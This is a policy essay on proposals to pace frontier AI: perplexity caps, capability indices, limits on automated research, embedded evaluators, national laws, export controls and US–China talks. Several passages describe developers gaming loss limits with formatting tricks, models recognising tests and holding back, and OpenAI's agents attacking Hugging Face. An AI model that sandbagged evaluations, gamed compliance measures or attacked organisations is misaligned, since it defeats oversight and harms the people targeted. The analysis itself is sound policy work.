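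In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on internal code kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

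That range may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

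Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, whether people or AI systems did the research behind it. He therefore proposes shared limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. "We must establish a stopping point," he told *MIT Technology Review*, as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

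His essay sets no number for the first limit and names nobody to enforce it. Several OpenAI employees said it was not a specific proposal (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Companies cannot yet compare their losses because each uses its own code as the test text and they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80, but if the other splits it into 1,250, its loss per token is 0.64. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. Both problems can be fixed. An outside body could write a shared test text, and *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes a way to convert scores to a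 common token count.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply. He objected that loss does not show gains from reinforcement learning, that companies can shift the loss figure by changing how they train or test, and that a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He doesn't rule out using loss as one measure among several.

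oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores well below o3. Mowshowitz similarly points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who used ChatGPT in those years would have noticed more progress than the change in loss suggests.

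Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. He used the loss and release date of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for closed models, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a cap would move researchers from pretraining to the later stages.

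Deliberate cheating could be quite easy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A subtler trick might be to train a model to predict formatting marks badly. For example, a company might have a model with a loss of 0.70 when the minimum allowed is 0.75. If one token in 50 is a formatting mark, which the model would normally predict with a probability of 0.5, training it to give those marks a probability of 0.001 instead raises the loss to 0.82, and the model appears to comply. Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities.

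They worry more about overhang, which is progress that builds up unused behind a limit. Researchers could keep finding better algorithms while the limit stopped them from training better models. If a company then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the algorithms, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They would therefore limit algorithmic research as well. They still support a perplexity limit, because a delay is useful unless the later jump does more harm than the delay prevented.

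### Combined capability scores

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known measure of overall capability. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

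1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability (C) equals the test's difficulty (D) scores 50%, and one for which a(C − D) is 2 scores 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models do not all have to take the same tests, because overlaps between their results link the tests.

A pact based on loss alone would have missed the 2024 acceleration in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April of that year, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss curve shows no comparable change until 2026.

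An average benchmark score can hide a specific danger, such as skill at designing pathogens. Benchmarks are also mostly designed to prevent inflated scores, but developers under a cap would want low ones, and could get them by giving a model few tools or little time to think. The model might also recognise the test and hold back, a problem Pachocki expects to get worse. Developers usually run a full set of tests only on a finished model, which may by then already be dangerous to have inside the company. By contrast, they can watch the loss during pretraining and stop at an agreed level.

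Rivals would also need to use the same tests. According to *Epoch AI*, a short reference page, Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on private benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Outsiders also have to take the results of private tests on trust.

### A speed limit on automated research

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five elements for a law on frontier AI. One is a set of "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Another is pacing the frontier, which he lists separately since a model can be very capable without being in charge of building its successor. The other three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

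A rule that limits the pace of AI development needs something measurable to limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A rule based on oversight could let AI do most of the research if people checked enough of it. That would fit Kaplan's stated aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement "without human oversight".

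All three depend on definitions that a company could stretch. If a person suggests an experiment in one sentence and an agent writes and runs it, it is unclear which of them did the research. Compute is easier to count, but it still has to be labelled by purpose. OpenAI uses about 20% extra compute for safety monitoring, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, but better monitoring can also make agents more useful.

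Anthropic's early attempts to measure automation were weak. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

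A waiting period is simpler to define. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research is a small example. If each generation of AI took 60 days to build the next, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by about a fifth. If each generation took only 14 days, the same wait would halve the speed. A waiting period therefore matters more as research accelerates, while a fixed compute cap matters less. However, older models could keep working during the wait, and the company would need to prove that nobody had used the new one early.

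### Embedded evaluators

Most of these limits need someone inside the company to check them, and in Amodei's plan embedded evaluators would do this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

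*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can redact sensitive details. Three weeks later, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions.

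An earlier exercise went more smoothly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies decided which private evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. That exercise was about whether agents might cause harm inside a company, while the October assessment was about how fast AI was accelerating research, which is what rivals in a pact would most want to know and what each company has the strongest reason to hide.

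To keep each developer's methods secret, evaluators could tell the other companies only whether that developer was under the limit. The other companies would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing the evidence.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

In the United States, the bank supervisors whom Amodei takes as his model are public employees with a legal right to see a bank's records. Their agencies can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send the supervisors away. Banks pay for some of this supervision, but the fees are compulsory.

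METR has none of these powers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR also has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

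METR's record is better than this suggests. It published its criticism of Anthropic's February report and disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted in the autumn. But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Six people also can't follow everything a frontier company and its agents do, so they depend on staff to tell them where to look.

Money is another source of influence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a non-profit that takes donations, but AI companies also give it access to their models and free tokens to use them. It could not do much of its work without that access, which is a kind of operational dependence. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic, so its independence is harder to defend. METR has contributed to AEF-1, a standard for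 the independence, access and openness of outside evaluations, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). A pact could require evaluators to meet such a standard, which would address Desai's complaint that the White House accord never defines independence.

Legal powers would not guarantee effective oversight. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had not yet fixed 31 problems that its supervisors had already identified. Those supervisors could have forced the bank to act sooner, whereas METR can only publish its findings, with redactions. Amodei's proposed law would require companies to admit evaluators, so a company could no longer remove them over unfavourable findings.

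## What a national government can compel

METR can inspect Anthropic only with Anthropic's permission, but a government can order a company to hand over documents. It can also fine the company, make it apply for a licence, restrict its supply of chips and stop it from selling a product. Companies have none of these powers over their rivals.

The US government already has several of these powers under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. LawAI, a legal research group, surveyed them in *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report on their training of large models, their protection of the weights and their safety test results. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The act also lets the president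 allocate scarce goods, so a president could in theory reserve AI chips for companies that met safety conditions, but none has used that power since the Cold War. LawAI concluded that a full licensing system for frontier models would need new legislation.

A government has the least power over developers with no staff, customers or suppliers in its country. It also loses power over a model once the developer publishes the weights. American export rules cover software, but LawAI notes that they generally exempt anything the public can freely download and pass on.

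### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to ban foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most powerful models. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such controls could also affect businesses whose internal tools or AI agents automatically send requests to a controlled model.

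The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get around their safeguards). Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details, and that the one technique it had seen had revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but outsiders could not easily tell who was right because the government had not set out its evidence.

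The ban lasted a little over two weeks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then relaxed the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to give federal reviewers its frontier models before release. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

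The US government can therefore take a leading closed model off the market worldwide within hours, without a new law. In this case, however, it acted without a public standard that Anthropic could have tried to meet. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to four named risks and add protections against political favouritism. The same order would have achieved much less against an open-weight model.

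### Rules in California, New York, Europe and China

The laws written specifically for frontier models are mostly less strict than the June order. The table compares three of these laws with China's rules for generative AI, which have a different purpose.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act | China's interim measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | August 2023 |
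| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar thresholds to California's | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations, or by designation | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China, whatever the model's size |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, maintain cybersecurity | For services that could sway public opinion, pass a security assessment and register |
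| Time limit for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Promptly, for illegal content |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
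| Power to stop a release | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Under SB 53, a large developer can write its own safety framework, but the state can fine it for breaking that framework. The developer must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, which rules on model releases would miss. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. The evidence should then help legislators write better laws. But a company that promises little is less likely to break its framework, so the law could reward vague commitments like those that critics found in Anthropic's rewritten policy.

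California also defines serious incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that points to a greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have qualified. The state is investigating it anyway, and *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI at the end of September. The attorney general could make this demand under his general powers of investigation, without a frontier AI law. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, notes that the Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

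The compute threshold may be the law's biggest weakness. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of rules and proposals, uses Epoch AI's public estimates from May 2026. Those estimates put only three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fell below 10^26, so California's definition of a frontier model could exclude some of the most capable models in the world. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but it cannot change them itself.

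The fines are also small compared with what developers stand to gain. In the two-lab example, the penalty that made both labs careful was 40% of the prize. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove, while SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required annual outside audits and allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A first fine for a model that cost $200 million to train could have reached $20 million.

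New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. New York's law has a shorter reporting deadline and no whistleblower protection. Illinois has since made outside audits compulsory. CSIS notes that California and New York had both considered compulsory outside checks, then dropped them.

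### How European and Chinese rules differ

The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models basic duties on technical documentation and copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The act gives little detail on how to do this, so a voluntary code of practice sets it out. Companies must show that they comply, either by following the code or in some other way. The code generally requires outside evaluation, but companies can avoid it if a model is similar to one already considered safe or if they cannot find suitable experts.

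OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but not the main duties for general-purpose models.

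Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer with annual revenue of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion. The EU's power to restrict or recall a model is probably a stronger deterrent, since a recall would cost the company its European sales. However, the act applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it would largely not cover a developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research in California.

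China already checks many AI services before launch, but mostly for dangers other than loss of control. Its 2023 interim measures require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, assessors try at least 1,000 test questions and accept the model only if at least 90% of its answers are satisfactory. The standard lists 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and infringement of privacy, but barely covers loss of control. The measures also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public.

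Since then, China has introduced rules on labelling AI-generated content, and its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks. The state could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the registration system without building a new licensing process. It would still need people who could run the tests and a way to cover models that a company uses only internally.

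### American federal policy

In June 2026, Trump signed an order on vetting frontier models. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a White House ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Under the order, classified tests determine which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to need review. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

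The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as formally voluntary but notes how many procedures it creates, including tests run by the National Security Agency. The order against Fable 5 came ten days later, and a developer that had seen this might not feel entirely free to refuse a review. By then, five leading developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, evaluate models before release.

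Officials finished the detailed vetting framework in August but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that some open models would be exempt. The exemption would spare some developers a burden, but models that nobody can recall after release would go unvetted. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still secret on 10 September. Stan (2026) objected in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had seen the rules while most open-source developers had not. Some secrecy is reasonable, because companies could train their models to pass published tests. It is harder to see why the procedures and the companies' duties should be secret too.

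The administration also wants a light federal law that would override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump responded that December with an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. The order cannot cancel state laws by itself, so the decision rests with Congress and the courts. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have temporarily suspended certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, which is not a frontier safety law.

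Whether overriding state law would increase the risk depends on what replaces it. A federal law with the same duties would spare companies from following several slightly different texts and would cover developers the three states cannot reach. A federal law that only cancelled state rules would remove most of today's compulsory disclosure. Support for disclosure is fairly broad. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules.

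Amodei's five-part proposal of November goes much further and includes speed limits on automated research. The most far-reaching bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover systems already in use.

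The bill has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban may have a better chance of passing because it overlaps with Amodei's speed limits.

### Export controls

A country can also slow foreign developers by restricting what its companies sell them. The US Commerce Department lists more than 3,000 types of item, including advanced AI chips, that exporters may need a licence to send abroad. The rules can also apply when a foreign buyer resells an item, and to foreign products made with American technology. A separate Entity List names companies that exporters need a licence to supply with many more goods.

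For years these rules left a large gap, because a Chinese developer that could not freely import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the American response, which took effect on 19 November. The government now requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Enforcement will depend partly on data-centre owners knowing who their customers really are, which is difficult if a developer rents through an intermediary.

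The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely. A company's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Moonshot's average lag would therefore grow by about three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. The estimate of the release interval comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot may find other chips.

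The controls have limited compute more than capability, since Moonshot's best model is only about three months behind. Nobody can observe how close it would be without them. DeepSeek says one of its models already serves substantial customer traffic on Huawei's newest chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Serving a finished model is easier than training a new one, but the controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to improve at both.

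American policy has not been consistent either. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A year later, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill.

Critics argue that export controls make an agreement with China harder to reach. From China's point of view, the controls hold its companies back no matter how carefully they behave. If the Chinese government thinks the real aim is American dominance, it has less reason to believe that a safety agreement is about safety. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and the United States will lose bargaining power if China succeeds.

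Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". The larger lead from these controls would give American developers more time to slow down before a rival caught up, and China might accept limits in return for access to chips. The two governments made a similar trade in late 2025, when the United States suspended an expansion of its Entity List rules for a year and China suspended new controls on rare earths. But Washington can trade export controls for limits only if it is willing to relax them, and holding the line suggests that it isn't.

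### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also punish a company for being more cautious than the government wants. Anthropic sought assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused to accept any restrictions, and in early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That label can exclude a company's products from defence work, and officials had previously used it against firms with links to foreign adversaries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic cooperate.

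Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had issued it under two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to TNW's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

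The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or disable the army's software during a war. But a developer needs some control over its models after release to correct dangerous behaviour or stop misuse. If governments treat that control as a threat, careful companies may lose contracts to those that hand over their models without conditions.

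The Pentagon also has a reasonable case. An elected government arguably has a better claim than a private company to decide which lawful military uses are acceptable, and the legitimacy argument against a few companies deciding for everyone applies here too. The designation made Anthropic's restrictions more expensive to keep but did not force the company to drop them, and the department could buy from OpenAI or another rival instead.

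### Whether one market can set the world's rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread when companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. If frontier AI companies did the same, the rules of a single large market could protect people far beyond its borders without a treaty.

This argument has some merit for training. A company usually trains one model for the whole world, so a rule that affects the model's data, security or testing will also benefit users in other countries. Similarly, the June order banned only foreign nationals from using Fable 5, but Americans also lost access because Anthropic did not separate its users by nationality.

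Companies can more easily vary what they release in each country. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. A company can also keep its most dangerous model for internal use, or decide that the European market isn't worth the effort of complying. Chinese developers can rely on their large home market, and once they publish a model's weights, people in countries with no rules can download them.

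Governments have nevertheless adopted similar rules. SB 53 has counterparts in New York and Illinois, and CSIS finds that the American and European approaches both include safety frameworks, risk assessments and measures to reduce risk. But CSIS doubts that Europe caused the similarity. Biden's 2023 order introduced the 10^26 threshold that most American bills now use, and many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups advised legislators on both sides of the Atlantic. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and later helped lead work on the European code. These rules may have spread partly because leading companies had already adopted similar practices. The newer state bills do not include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

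### Governments in the race

National law can stop a race between companies in one country, but governments can race each other. CSIS says the Trump administration's main aim is for the United States to win the global AI race, especially against China. A government with that aim may use its powers to speed up developers, for example by overriding state laws or buying from the least restrictive supplier. Bessent's view that the United States cannot pause because China won't follows the same reasoning that keeps two labs hasty in the worked example.

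The governments with the strongest rules also tend to have the least at stake in the AI race. The EU can recall a frontier model, but none of the leading developers is European. All three are in the United States, where federal vetting is voluntary. The American government could still require security, testing and incident reports without slowing American companies much, and better security would make it harder for rivals to catch up by stealing the companies' work. But a government that fears a foreign rival will want some evidence that the rival is slowing down before it limits the speed of its own developers.

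## What governments have agreed about AI so far

The agreements states have made about AI since 2023 give governments little evidence of their rivals' restraint. In most of them, states commit to meet, to pool research, or to follow principles that each state interprets for itself. The table groups the main agreements by what states agreed to do.

| What states agree to do | Main examples | Role of the United States and China |
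| --- | --- | --- |
| Talk | AI summits; UN Global Dialogue; US–China dialogue | Both have attended the summits; the bilateral dialogue is their own |
| Share evidence | International AI Safety Report; UN scientific panel; US–China incident channel | Both agreed to the channel; the US voted against the UN panel's membership |
| Test models together | Network of national AI institutes | The US is a founding member; China is outside |
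| Follow principles | Declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi | Both endorsed the first and last |
| Accept limits | EU AI Act; Council of Europe convention | Neither is bound |

The EU AI Act is the only international agreement on AI that puts binding limits on frontier developers, and the EU's 27 member states already shared a parliament and a court when it was adopted. No agreement that includes the United States or China limits what a company may train, use internally or release.

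### Four summits

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop their own national policies.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China took part but did not sign. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no thresholds. About 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the statement covered national security too little and lacked practical clarity on global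 governance.

In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. It dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary measures. The summit declarations have therefore gained signatories as their commitments have become weaker, although the commitments made at Bletchley were already modest.

### Shared evidence and joint tests

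The most useful product of the Bletchley summit may be the International AI Safety Report, a research review that Yoshua Bengio leads with experts nominated by about 30 countries. It gives governments a common account of the risks but makes no policy recommendations.

Several governments also set up institutes to test models. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members have run the same tests on the same models to learn how much differences in method change the results. A treaty that relied on tests would need this work, because otherwise two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed a limit. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Joining the network does not give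 members the right to inspect a company's models.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day, but a signatory is not bound by the treaty's duties unless it ratifies. The treaty comes into force only after five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, and it had not done so by the end of 2025.

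The treaty's duties would also leave out most of the danger from frontier AI. They apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but each state can choose how to deal with other companies. The treaty excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and exempts most research and development until a system is available for use. States must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but each state decides for itself.

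### The UN and China's new organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The panel does not cover military AI. The Global Dialogue is a meeting for governments and other interested groups, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against.

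The UN Security Council also discussed AI on 23 September 2026. Amodei told the council that "no company, and no nation can manage this alone", according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. He proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to check each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thought the bigger danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, safeguards on closed American models stopped his staff from using those models for defence, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

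China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, it appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". An organisation focused on access to AI could still agree on safety standards, but it would do so without the United States, which has the three leading developers.

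### The US–China talks before September 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with the Americans sending technical experts and the Chinese sending political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

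That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. The two countries held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

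Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Expectations for the first meeting were low. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, thought it might at best settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Bessent, who led the American side, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

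### What the two governments wrote down in September

The leaders met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government then published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passage on AI from each account, and the two are nearly identical.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
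| Dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agree on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

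The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI throughout. It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

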